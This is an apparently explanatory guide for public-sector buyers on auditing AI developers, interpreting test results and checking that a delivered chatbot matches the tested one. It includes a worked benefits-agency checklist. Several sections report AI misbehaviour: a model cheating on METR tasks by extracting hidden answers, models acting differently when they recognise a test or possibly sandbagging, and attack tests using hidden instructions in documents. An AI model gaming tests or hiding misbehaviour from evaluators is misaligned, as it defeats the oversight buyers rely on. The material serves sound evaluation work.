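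AVERI's ties to other organizations show how small this field is. Its funders include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 standard, and Fathom, which sponsored California's new law on AI auditors, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Brundage says that no donor provides most of AVERI's money and discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have offered it free use of their models. A buyer should expect the same disclosure from any auditor, though these ties don't make AVERI's proposal wrong.

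The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators founded in December 2025, has written a first standard for these arrangements, AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and forbids payment that depends on the results. It also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, its scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publishing. AEF-1 sets conditions for the evaluator's work, so a developer could do badly in an evaluation that met all of them. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one for full audits.

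As a longer-term solution, the group proposes a body to oversee auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. Buyers without technical staff would benefit most, because checking an accreditation is much easier than checking an audit.

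### Deep access and secrecy

Developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research on this access, including evidence that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns that the access evaluators receive shapes their whole method. For example, auditors who cannot switch off a model's safety filters may learn that it refuses to write malicious code, but not whether it could write the code if someone got past the filters.

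Auditors also need access to the complete system. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* describes how evaluators used to ask a model a question and judge the answer, but current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. A test through a plain chat window could miss what the model does with those tools.

The developer has good reasons to worry about giving this access, because someone could steal the weights, and an auditor who works for several developers could accidentally pass on trade secrets. The group suggests that auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored laptops, and that different auditors see different parts of the operation. Companies planning a merger already use similar methods to examine each other's confidential records.

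The auditor also has to keep its test questions secret from the developer, just as US agencies keep theirs from sellers. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which the auditor can test the model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

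Secrecy also limits what the buyer sees. Under the proposal, the full report would go to the developer's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. Outsiders would get a summary of the scope, level and conclusions, which the auditor would confirm is fair. The full report would explain any exclusions, such as areas where the developer refused access. A buyer should ask for that explanation, because "out of scope" could mean that a risk was irrelevant or that the auditor was not allowed to look. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the group wants the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can.

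### State laws and the supply of auditors

The proposal estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI at specialist organisations. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, another non-profit, had 15 to 20. Several American states passed laws in 2026 that could enlarge this workforce.

| Law | Who has to act | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
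| California SB 813 | A state agency | Criteria and procedures for designating "independent verification organizations" | By 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration with the state | By 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A yearly independent audit concerning catastrophic risk | From 2028 |

California's governor signed both of the state's bills on 9 September. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to decide how an auditor can earn or lose the state's designation. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. The statute sets 2028 as the deadline for the agency's preparations, though Kalkar and colleagues describe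 it as the deadline for auditors to receive the designation.

A designated auditor may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the findings. California's rule is therefore compatible with AAL-1 and AAL-2, but an auditor paid by the developer would not meet the proposal's conditions for AAL-3. Each designated auditor must also send the state a yearly report on its methods and changes to its funding. A buyer could use these reports to vet an auditor, but they need not include the results of any particular audit.

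SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an auditor. It requires the agency to state publicly that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. A seller who advertises a chatbot as "California-approved" because a designated auditor examined it would be misusing the law, since the state designates only the auditor. If someone sues over harm from the chatbot, an audit under a standard identified through the law counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

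AB 1405 sets up the register of auditors. CIO Dive reports that it comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

Of the three laws, only Illinois's creates demand for audits by requiring developers to undergo them. It may do so before California's designation is well established, so some of the first Illinois auditors could have no state credential. A "yearly audit" might also mean three weeks of black-box testing or six months of interviews and log checks. A buyer who receives an Illinois audit should check what access the auditors had and what methods they used before comparing it with another developer's.

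Other governments are trying variations. Connecticut's pilot lets the state select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by federally licensed organisations. In Europe, according to Fortune, a voluntary code of practice expects developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing.

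### What the buyer of one product learns

Brundage's group wants auditors to examine the whole company because a sound finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve a developer's main product while missing an internal tool with much broader permissions. A developer might protect its public service well but leave the stored model weights exposed. A model that refuses harmful requests in chat might still do harm when a customer connects it to other software.

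Kalkar and colleagues instead argue that an audit finding should apply to one defined service or decision process, not to a developer, a family of models or a brand. They want the audit record to list the version, components, permitted uses, affected people, data, tools and safeguards, along with anything the auditor left out. They also say that a finding should not transfer automatically to a different workflow or group of users, and that an evaluator should review it whenever an updated model goes into use.

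The benefits chatbot shows why a buyer should side mostly with Kalkar and colleagues. Suppose the seller builds the chatbot on a frontier model and adds its own instructions and a database of benefit rules. The model's developer then passes an AAL-2 audit. The agency learns from the audit that the developer probably reported its safety tests honestly and followed its release procedure. The agency could not have found this out on its own, and the information matters if it worries about theft or tampering.

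But the auditors never saw the benefit rules. If the seller's database contains last year's income limits, the chatbot will refuse eligible claimants even if every finding in the audit is correct. The seller may also use a customised version of the model, with different safeguards, that the auditors did not sample. An AAL-4 audit would not solve either problem, because it would only make the agency more confident about the developer. The agency would do better to spend its money on testing the chatbot with closed claims.

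A developer-level audit is more useful when the buyer is mainly worried about the model itself. For example, a defence ministry that wants an AI agent to write and correct sensitive software needs to know whether anyone could have tampered with the model's training, and whether the model behaves differently when it is not being tested. These questions are hard to answer from outside the developer. The ministry would still have to test the agent on its own network, with the permissions it will have in use, but the audit would support several claims in the evidence package.

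### An audit as a condition of purchase

Brundage's group suggests that governments require an audit before they buy AI services for high-stakes sectors such as health and defence. The tender would state the assurance level, the risks the audit must cover and the accreditation the auditor must hold. Naming all three is sensible because if a hospital asked only for "an independent audit", a bidder could offer a short test of whether the model helps with cyberattacks, which has little to do with medical advice.

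The group admits that purchasing rules cannot cover the whole industry, since not all frontier developers sell to governments. Its example is Safe Superintelligence Inc., which may not prioritize outside customers at all. Insurers, investors and private customers might put pressure on such companies, but the group is unsure how much, so it also discusses direct legal requirements.

Timing is another difficulty. A tender that required bidders to have an AAL-2 audit today might attract no valid bids, and the first developer to complete one could briefly be the only eligible bidder. The suspended assessments for US defence contractors showed the risk of setting a deadline that requires far more assessors than are available. Brundage fears that unrealistic deadlines would lead auditors to produce many low-quality audits. The buyer could instead accept an AAL-1 report at award and require an AAL-2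 audit under the contract, with a deadline that moves if no qualified auditor is available.

A duty to admit auditors is hard to enforce when the seller builds on someone else's model, because a ten-person company cannot make a frontier developer let them in. But the seller can promise to move the product to another model if the developer refuses, and to pay for the new acceptance test. The buyer should get a price for that switch before signing.

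An audit can also stop applying during the contract. The group wants every audit conclusion to list the facts it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material, so the contract has to define which changes count and provide the usual notice, remedies and right to stay on the old model.

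## What test results can and cannot show a buyer

Accuracy figures for an AI system come from running it on a set of cases and counting the mistakes. Suppose the seller of the benefits chatbot gives the agency a one-page report that lists no wrongful refusals in 300 test claims from eligible people. The report may be honest and still mislead the agency. The test may have used too few claims, or claims unlike the agency's own, and the marking may have been faulty. The model may have detected the test and behaved differently, or the seller may deliver a different system from the one tested.

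### What a clean test proves

A system can pass every test case and still have a failure rate above zero. If each claim has a probability p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of n correct results is (1 − p)^n. A chatbot that wrongly refuses 1% of eligible claimants has a 37% chance of handling 100 test claims from eligible claimants without a mistake, and about a 5% chance of handling 300.

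To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, the agency looks for the p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. If the true failure rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p. To claim a failure rate under 1% with 95% confidence, a seller needs 299 trials without a failure. A claim of under 0.1% needs 2,995.

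| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrongful refusals still possible per 3,000 eligible claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 89 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 |

The seller's 300 clean claims are barely enough to support "under 1%". The upper bound is much higher for any smaller group of claimants. If only 50 of the claimants had limited English, the bound for them is 5.8%.

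The seller can still support "under 1%" after a single failure, but needs 473 trials to do so. The buyer should fix the number of trials in advance and ask for the results of every run. If the seller runs a 300-claim test five times on a chatbot with a 1% failure rate, there is about a 22% chance that at least one run has no failures, and the seller could then show only that run.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the seller wrote 100 claims and reworded each one 30 ways to make 3,000 trials. If the chatbot misunderstands a rule, it will probably get most wordings of that claim wrong. If all 30 wordings of each claim succeed or fail together, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. When the results are only partly correlated, statisticians often divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m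 is the number of wordings per claim and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 194 independent trials, and the bound is about 1.5%.

The agency can avoid most of this problem by randomly sampling different real claims and counting claims instead of prompts. But if an officer needs five minutes to confirm the right outcome of a claim, 3,000 claims take 250 hours. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 claims and 25,000 hours.

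For failures that must be that rare, the buyer needs a safeguard outside the model, like the $200 limit in the retailer's payment software. Testers who attack the system can find rare failures sooner, but they choose the hardest cases, so their results do not show the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Faulty tests and scoring rules

A test can have enough cases and still grade answers wrongly. This has happened with two well-known coding benchmarks, which are published sets of test tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem in a real software project and writes a fix, and hidden automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended moving to a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

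OpenAI audited the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems made up at least 16% of the benchmark. The best models scored 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for much of their apparent failure on the rest.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and confirmed 200 as broken, while human software engineers, with five assigned to each task, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The other 445 tasks were not reviewed as closely, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI's own models compete on the benchmark, so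 an outside audit would be useful.

The faults fell into four main types, all of which could appear in a test of the benefits chatbot.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Example in a chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Too low | The marking script rejects "412.5" because the answer key has "412.50" |
| Underspecified prompts | Too low | The claim omits the household size, which the answer depends on |
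| Low-coverage tests | Too high | The script checks the decision but not the amount |
| Misleading prompts | Too low | The instructions quote last year's income limit, but the key uses this year's |

A buyer cannot correct for these faults by adding 30 points to every score, because some models must have passed broken tasks. The leading models passed 80.3% of the tasks when only about 70% were sound. Small differences between sellers also mean little on such a benchmark, since a two-point lead is about 15 tasks and about 220 tasks are broken.

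Even when the tasks are sound, the result can depend on how the tester counts cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

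METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but a seller could have advertised any of them without inventing data.

A buyer should normally count cheating on a test as failure, because the shortcut probably won't exist in real work. The buyer should also ask how often the system cheated, since a system that gets around the rules of a test might get around the buyer's rules too. METR thinks this rate can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so it may be different in real work.

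To catch faulty marking, the agency can write the scoring rules before the test and have two officers independently mark a sample of answers, including some that passed. An engineer can also feed the marking script deliberately wrong answers to see whether it rejects them. These checks will not remove every doubt, because experts disagree. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the fault categories from the AI-assisted review in 74% of cases. If two officers disagree about a claim, the benefit rules may be unclear, which better marking cannot fix.

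### Tests on the buyer's own cases

Even perfect marking does not help if the test measures the wrong work, because a model can do well on coding tasks and still misread pay slips. Results also depend on the software around the model. In an experiment in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same added software raised one model's score on one measure to the maximum and left another model's unchanged. The paper recommends that test reports state the full configuration and which claims about real use the evidence supports. For the chatbot, the configuration would include the seller's instructions and the database of benefit rules.

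Questions and answers from published tests can also end up in a model's training data, because much of that data comes from the internet. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, even if the developer never meant to cheat. OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified too, and compared it to giving students the exam questions and answers beforehand.

The best remedy for both problems is buyer-held test data, which US federal agencies already have to use for independent evaluations. The benefits agency could prepare its 1,000 secret claims in five steps:

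1. Draw the claims at random from closed cases, preferably from after the end of the model's training data.
2. Have two officers decide each claim again under the current rules, without seeing the original decision, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
3. Remove the claimants' identities but keep the spelling mistakes, missing documents and odd formats.
4. Give the seller a separate set of 100 claims so that it can learn the format.
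5. Run the complete product on the 1,000 claims and record its version and settings.

Step 2 matters because the old decisions may be wrong. If the agency used them as the answer key, it would reward a chatbot for repeating its officers' past mistakes. The officers can also add claims from rare groups, but they should report those results separately, because the extra claims would distort the overall failure rate.

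Suppose the chatbot gets 98% right on the seller's test and 91% on the agency's. The gap could come from leaked questions or from harder claims, and the two scores alone do not show which. Either way, the agency should rely on the 91%, because its own claims are closer to the work it is buying. The failed claims also help show what the seller needs to fix.

Past claims cannot represent everything the chatbot will face. People may write to a chatbot differently from how they filled in the old form, and those who never managed to apply are missing from the records. The agency also has to replace the set periodically. At five minutes per officer per claim, two officers need about 167 hours in total for 1,000 new claims. Agencies that apply the same rules could share that work, but the claims would be more likely to leak if more people had copies.

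### Models that recognise a test

Even a secret and realistic set of claims is only useful if the system treats them as it would treat real ones. Language models can often tell when they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. A model can therefore follow rules more reliably in a test than it would in use. Test results can also be worse than performance in use, because a model that has worked out that nothing in the test is real might deliberately do badly or misbehave.

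Newer studies find that many models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. All did clearly better than chance, and each closed-source developer's newest model did better than its older ones. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but it does not show that they change their behaviour as a result.

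Other evidence suggests that whether a model recognises a test is only loosely connected to how it behaves. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found mostly weak links, in experiments on 37 open models, between recognising a test, behaving differently in it and being steerable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much the same as before. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. If a model recognises a test, the buyer therefore has a reason to look for other evidence, but the result may still be right.

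The risk that a model hides misbehaviour probably matters less when testing whether it can add up a claimant's income than when testing its conduct, such as whether an agent with access to payments stays within its permissions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch. It would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. A buyer should therefore be careful about treating a spotless result on a conduct test as proof of good conduct.

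The agency can make its test look more like normal work by sending closed claims through the usual channel at the usual pace. It can mix them with new claims that officers still decide themselves. After launch, officers can check a random sample of the chatbot's live decisions and compare the error rate with the test result. If the chatbot wrongly refused 0.5% of eligible people in the test but refuses 3% in use, the agency needs to act, whatever caused the difference.

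The model may still recognize the closed claims as a test from old dates or missing follow-up messages, and the comparison after launch reveals a problem only after it has affected claimants. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test, but few buyers have the necessary access.

### Whether the delivered system is the tested one

Many parts of a chatbot that runs on the seller's servers can change without its name changing, including the model, its standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters, databases, tools and settings. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became unusually agreeable after an update in April 2025. OpenAI reversed the change within four days, but the name stayed the same throughout, so customers could not tell which version they were using.

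An AI system can also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 made some of Claude's answers worse and went unnoticed for weeks. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

Version names are a weak check on whether a buyer is getting the system that was tested. OpenAI's older interface returned an identifier for the system behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis sent it the same question with the same settings about 69,600 times over two months. They received between 37 and 223 different identifiers for each of the six model names, including the dated versions that customers often treat as fixed. OpenAI does not document exactly what the identifier covers, and some of the differences may come from hardware that barely affects the answers. The experiment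 therefore does not show that the models changed, but a buyer cannot use these identifiers to confirm that a test report still applies.

A reseller may substitute a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model services from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed model identity checks. On a set of medical questions, one of Google's models scored about 84% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers. These resellers did not disclose where they got their access, so the results are weak evidence about a seller with an official contract.

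Asking a model for its name is a poor test of which model it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) made several models less likely to identify themselves correctly by instructing them to say they were Llama. They also trained classifiers to distinguish the text of original models from that of compressed copies, which are cheaper to run, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Checking the probabilities that a model assigns to each word works better, but many providers don't reveal them.

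More recent methods reveal more from text alone. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate copy of the promised model and measures how surprising each of the seller's answers would be if that model had written it. The seller's settings can make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method adjusts for that before counting the answers that still look out of place.

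When a different model answered about 10% of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits of ordinary honest services. An audit cost less than $0.16 in requests and took a few minutes of computing time.

The method has important gaps. In longer answers, it detected the previous release of the same model at most 7% of the time when that release ran on its developer's own platform, even when the older release handled a quarter of the requests. When another provider ran the same release for the same share of requests, the method detected it 98% of the time. The method is designed to accept some compressed copies as legitimate. It also needs the promised model's weights, so it doesn't work for most commercial frontier models.

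*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a rival method that also needs a genuine copy of the model. It uses ordinary-looking questions so that a dishonest provider cannot easily spot the audit and send those questions to the real model. Mei and colleagues found that their adaptation of this test detected nothing in their main short-answer trials at 10% substitution. Mei and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

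Chauvin and colleagues look for changes over time instead, which requires neither the weights nor a list of candidate models. They search for short inputs to which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two first words. Even a tiny change in the model can alter those odds, so they send the inputs repeatedly and check whether the mix of first words changes. They monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these matched a provider's public notice that it had switched customers to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service per year.

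The laboratory tests changed only the model's weights. The test inputs are also very short and unrelated to benefits, so the tests would probably miss many changes that matter to the agency.

| What changes | Would these tests through the interface notice? |
|---|---|
| Another model answers every request | Often, though a close relative can escape |
| Another model answers some requests | Often, with a few hundred requests and a copy of the promised model |
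| The seller compresses the model | Often not |
| The seller rewrites the system prompt | Perhaps, but it may look like a new model |
| The seller adds a filter for certain topics | Only if the test questions touch those topics |
| A benefit rule or a tool changes | Only if the test questions depend on it |

System prompts make an alarm hard to interpret. Mei and colleagues' method flagged one service in 79% to 99% of audits, although the service disclosed that it added its own system prompt. Almost every finished chatbot has such a prompt, so an alarm would not show that the seller had replaced the model. The agency may also have access only to the seller's chat window, where it cannot control the settings these methods rely on.

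If the seller delivers the software to the agency's own servers, the check is much easier. An engineer can compare the cryptographic hashes of the tested and delivered copies. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. A hosted service could offer something similar by running the model on secure hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that this needs the provider's cooperation and that the infrastructure for it doesn't yet exist at commercial scale. The seller would also have to include the prompt, filters and benefit rules in the record, and the buyer would still need to test whether a recorded change had made the answers worse.

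For most buyers, the practical solution is to retest the whole product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend combining occasional deep reviews with continuous automated monitoring. The benefits agency could run 200 closed claims through the chatbot every night and have an officer look at any decision that changed. This would catch a new model, a bad prompt or a wrong income limit, as long as it changed the decision on at least one of those claims.

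A seller can learn to recognise a fixed test set. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could send known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The agency can make this harder by replacing some of the test claims each week and also checking a random sample of live decisions. If officers recheck 200 live decisions a week and the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, they will find about ten errors a week instead of four. A rise from 2% to 2.5% would add only one error a week, so the officers could take months to notice it.

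## One purchase worked through at three levels

A benefits agency plans to buy one language-model product for three uses: summarising published reports for policy staff (level 1), answering claimants' questions about the rules (level 2), and recommending to claims officers whether to refuse a claim (level 3). The levels come from the illustrative scheme below. No government or standards body has adopted it, and a real agency would have to adapt the thresholds to its own law, caseload and budget.

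TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* explains that the same output can be low-risk as a private drafting suggestion and dangerous as an official finding. The agency therefore makes a separate decision for each of the three impact levels, and it may accept the product for summaries but reject it for refusals.

### The checklist

| Item | Level 1: summaries | Level 2: answers | Level 3: refusals |
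|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved use | The unit head has signed a list of permitted and banned tasks | The head of claimant services has signed it | The chief executive has signed it after reading an independent reviewer's comments |
| 2. Current process | None | The agency has measured how often call staff give wrong answers | The agency has measured how often officers wrongly refuse eligible people |
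| 3. Configuration | The seller has named the model and version | Also the standing instructions, filters and rules database | Also every outside company that handles a claim |
| 4. Agency data | The contract bans training on the agency's data | The seller keeps chat logs for 12 months, then deletes them | The seller keeps decision logs until the last appeal ends |
| 5. Accuracy | At most 1 of 46 summaries has a serious error | At most 1 of 236 answers is wrong | The product recommends refusing at most 1 of 947 eligible claimants |
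| 6. Groups | None | At most 1 of 236 answers is wrong in each language on offer | At most 1 wrongful recommendation per 236 eligible claimants in each group the agency named in advance |
| 7. Tester | Agency staff marked the summaries | Two officers marked each answer, and the seller had not seen the questions | A tester whom the seller does not pay ran the test |
| 8. Usefulness | None | The chatbot answers at least 70% of questions on permitted topics | The product makes a recommendation on at least half of all claims |
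| 9. Attack tests | Instructions hidden in 20 reports change no summary | 200 attempts expose no claimant's data | Instructions hidden in 200 claim documents change no recommendation |
| 10. Security | The seller has signed a security statement | An outside report less than a year old covers the service | The report covers every system that receives claims data |
| 11. Human review | A named editor checks each summary before use | A claimant can reach an officer within one working day | Officers catch at least 90 of 100 planted wrong refusals |
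| 12. Reasons | Each summary gives page references | Each answer links to the current rule | The log shows the rule and document behind each recommendation |
| 13. Accessibility | Staff who use screen readers can complete five common tasks | Claimants who use screen readers can do so | Officers who use screen readers can read the reasons and overrule the product |
| 14. Correction | Staff can report errors to the seller | A claimant who reports a wrong answer gets a correction within five working days | An officer who did not make the refusal decides the appeal within ten working days |
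| 15. Updates | The seller must give notice on the day | 14 days' notice, with test access | 30 days' notice, and no switch without the agency's written consent |
| 16. Stop and rollback | Staff can stop using the product without penalty | The seller must restore the last approved version within one working day | The agency can switch off recommendations itself, and officers have worked a full day without them |

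Higher levels also keep the conditions of the lower ones, except where a stricter condition replaces one. Items 4, 15 and 16 depend on contract terms, so the tender has to include those terms from the start.

Any of the conditions can go unmet. For example, an agency whose officers catch 89 of the 100 planted errors fails item 11, and someone then has to decide what to do.

Without item 8, a chatbot could pass item 5 by sending every question to an officer. It would never give a wrong answer, but it would not be worth buying.

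Many of the items come from published outlines, but most of the numbers do not. Item 12 is based on *Appendix F* (2026), in which the Council on Criminal Justice asks that complex systems be able to explain individual cases. The 14 days in item 15 come from a sample document that Rudzicz (2025), in *Responsible AI by Design*, wrote for students. For item 16, ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* adds that a system someone has stopped should stay off until a person deliberately restarts it.

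### How many cases to test

The failure-rate formula gives the size of each accuracy test once the agency has chosen a limit. The limits here are 10%, 2% and 0.5%. The 10% limit is loose because an editor checks every summary, and the 0.5% limit is strict because of the harm a wrongful refusal does.

| Level | What counts as a failure | Limit | Cases if none may fail | Cases if one may fail | Staff time for the larger test |
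|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary misstates a figure or omits a main finding | 10% | 29 | 46 | 15 hours |
| 2 | The chatbot answers a question wrongly | 2% | 149 | 236 | 39 hours |
| 3 | The product recommends refusing an eligible claimant | 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 225 hours |

The times assume that each summary takes 20 minutes and that two officers each spend five minutes on every answer or claim. Level 3 takes longest partly because only claims from eligible people count. If 70% of closed claims came from eligible people, the officers would have to review about 1,353 claims to find 947 that count.

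The checklist uses the larger tests because the smaller ones reject too many good products. A product that wrongly recommends refusal for 0.1% of eligible claimants, a fifth of the limit, would still have a 45% chance of being rejected for at least one failure in 598 claims. With 947 claims and one permitted failure, the chance of rejecting it falls to 24%. With 1,258 claims and two permitted failures, it falls to 13%, and the agency has to decide whether this reduction is worth another 74 hours of officers' time.

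The group tests in item 6 can reuse claims from the main sample. If a tenth of claimants have limited English, about 95 of the 947 will belong to that group, so the agency needs about 141 more from it. The agency has to check groups separately because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. In Rudzicz's sample document, a fictional tool scores 0.80 out of 1 overall but 0.76 for older people, below its minimum of 0.78 for any group.

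The agency should add a set of difficult claims to the random ones. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a set of 50 disputed decisions from California's food assistance programme, each with the agency's reasons, the claimant's objections and the outcome. The decisions covered five parts of the eligibility rules, including income, residency and student status. The agency could build a similar set from its own appeals to test whether the product repeats its officers' past mistakes. Appeals are not a random sample, so these results should not count towards the failure rate.

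Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) suggests that a general model would miss the level 2 limit by a wide margin. It tests models on questions about SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, using marking criteria that experts validated. On 12 October 2026 the best of 50 models, all able to search the web and ask follow-up questions, scored 76.93%. In an earlier comparison, the average score was 28.2% with neither ability, and follow-up questions helped far more than web search.

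The benchmark covers many states, and models did badly on local procedures that agencies do not publish. A chatbot that covers one agency and has that agency's internal rules should do better. The agency can make this more likely by limiting the chatbot to topics whose rules it has been given, and by letting it ask about a claimant's circumstances before it answers.

### The evidence package

TAIRC, a research organisation that does not certify products, defines a minimum viable evidence package as the smallest connected record that lets an independent reviewer understand the proposed use, examine the main claims, see who holds authority, and decide what to do with the system. The package may be much thinner for summaries than for benefit decisions, but TAIRC warns against dropping a whole class of evidence because the stakes are low, so every level includes all eight files below. At level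 1, the whole package might be ten pages long.

| File and author | Claim it supports | Depth at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Event that voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and authority: the agency's service manager | The right official has accepted the risk of a defined use | 1: one page. 2: also topics and affected groups. 3: full impact assessment with an independent review | A new task or a new group of users |
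| System identity and configuration: the seller, with checks by the agency's engineer | The agency tested the product it is receiving | 1: model and version. 2: all components. 3: also all companies in the chain | A change to any listed component |
| Data: the seller and the agency's data officer | The product uses current rules and protects personal data | 1: data terms. 2: also sources and storage. 3: also a map of where each claim goes | A new source, rule or storage location |
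| Performance: agency staff, or an outside tester at level 3 | The error rate is below the limit | 1: 46 summaries. 2: 236 answers. 3: 947 eligible claimants, group results and decided appeals | A new model, instruction or rule, or a leak of the test cases |
| Safety and security tests: the seller at level 1, an outside assessor above it | Attackers cannot expose data or change results | 1: signed statement and 20 attacks. 2: outside report and 200 attacks. 3: also attacks through claim documents | A new model, instruction, tool or connection, or a serious security flaw |
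| Human review: the head of claims | People catch the product's mistakes | 1: editor's name. 2: route to an officer. 3: results with planted errors | A new model, instruction or screen, a higher workload or a clear change in how often officers overrule the product |
| Contract rights: the agency's lawyer | The agency can test, refuse updates, stop and leave | 1: short terms. 2: also notice and rollback. 3: also consent to updates and audit rights | An amendment, renewal or takeover of the seller |
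| Change and incident plan: the seller and agency together | They can find a fault, restore service and trace who suffered | 1: a contact. 2: a written plan. 3: a plan that both have rehearsed | A failed rehearsal, or the retirement of the backup version |

When an event voids a file, the agency stops relying on that file until its author updates it. TAIRC notes that a package can become misleading without containing a false statement, because the model card and test report still accurately describe the old system.

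TAIRC would have the agency write the first file itself before looking at products, because a buyer who has not defined the task may be impressed by a fluent demonstration of something else. The full impact assessment at level 3 can follow the federal memorandum on using AI, in which OMB asks agencies to compare the expected benefit with existing processes. That comparison can also change the limits. A product that wrongly refuses 0.5% of eligible claimants would be a great improvement if officers now wrongly refuse 3%, but if they wrongly refuse 0.2%, the agency should set a stricter limit or keep its current process.

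For the configuration file, ForHumanity suggests a bill of materials that lists software, hardware, outside companies and data flows. It also wants test reports to give the version number of each component, so the engineer can compare the two lists line by line. For the performance file, OMB accepts tests in which an agency queries the service and observes its outputs, so access to the model's code is not required.

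The performance file should also describe the errors. For summaries, TAIRC would separately count unsupported claims, wrong citations, missing legal provisions and reliance on outdated rules. Two products with the same score could make very different errors, and an editor can catch a wrong page number more easily than a missing exception.

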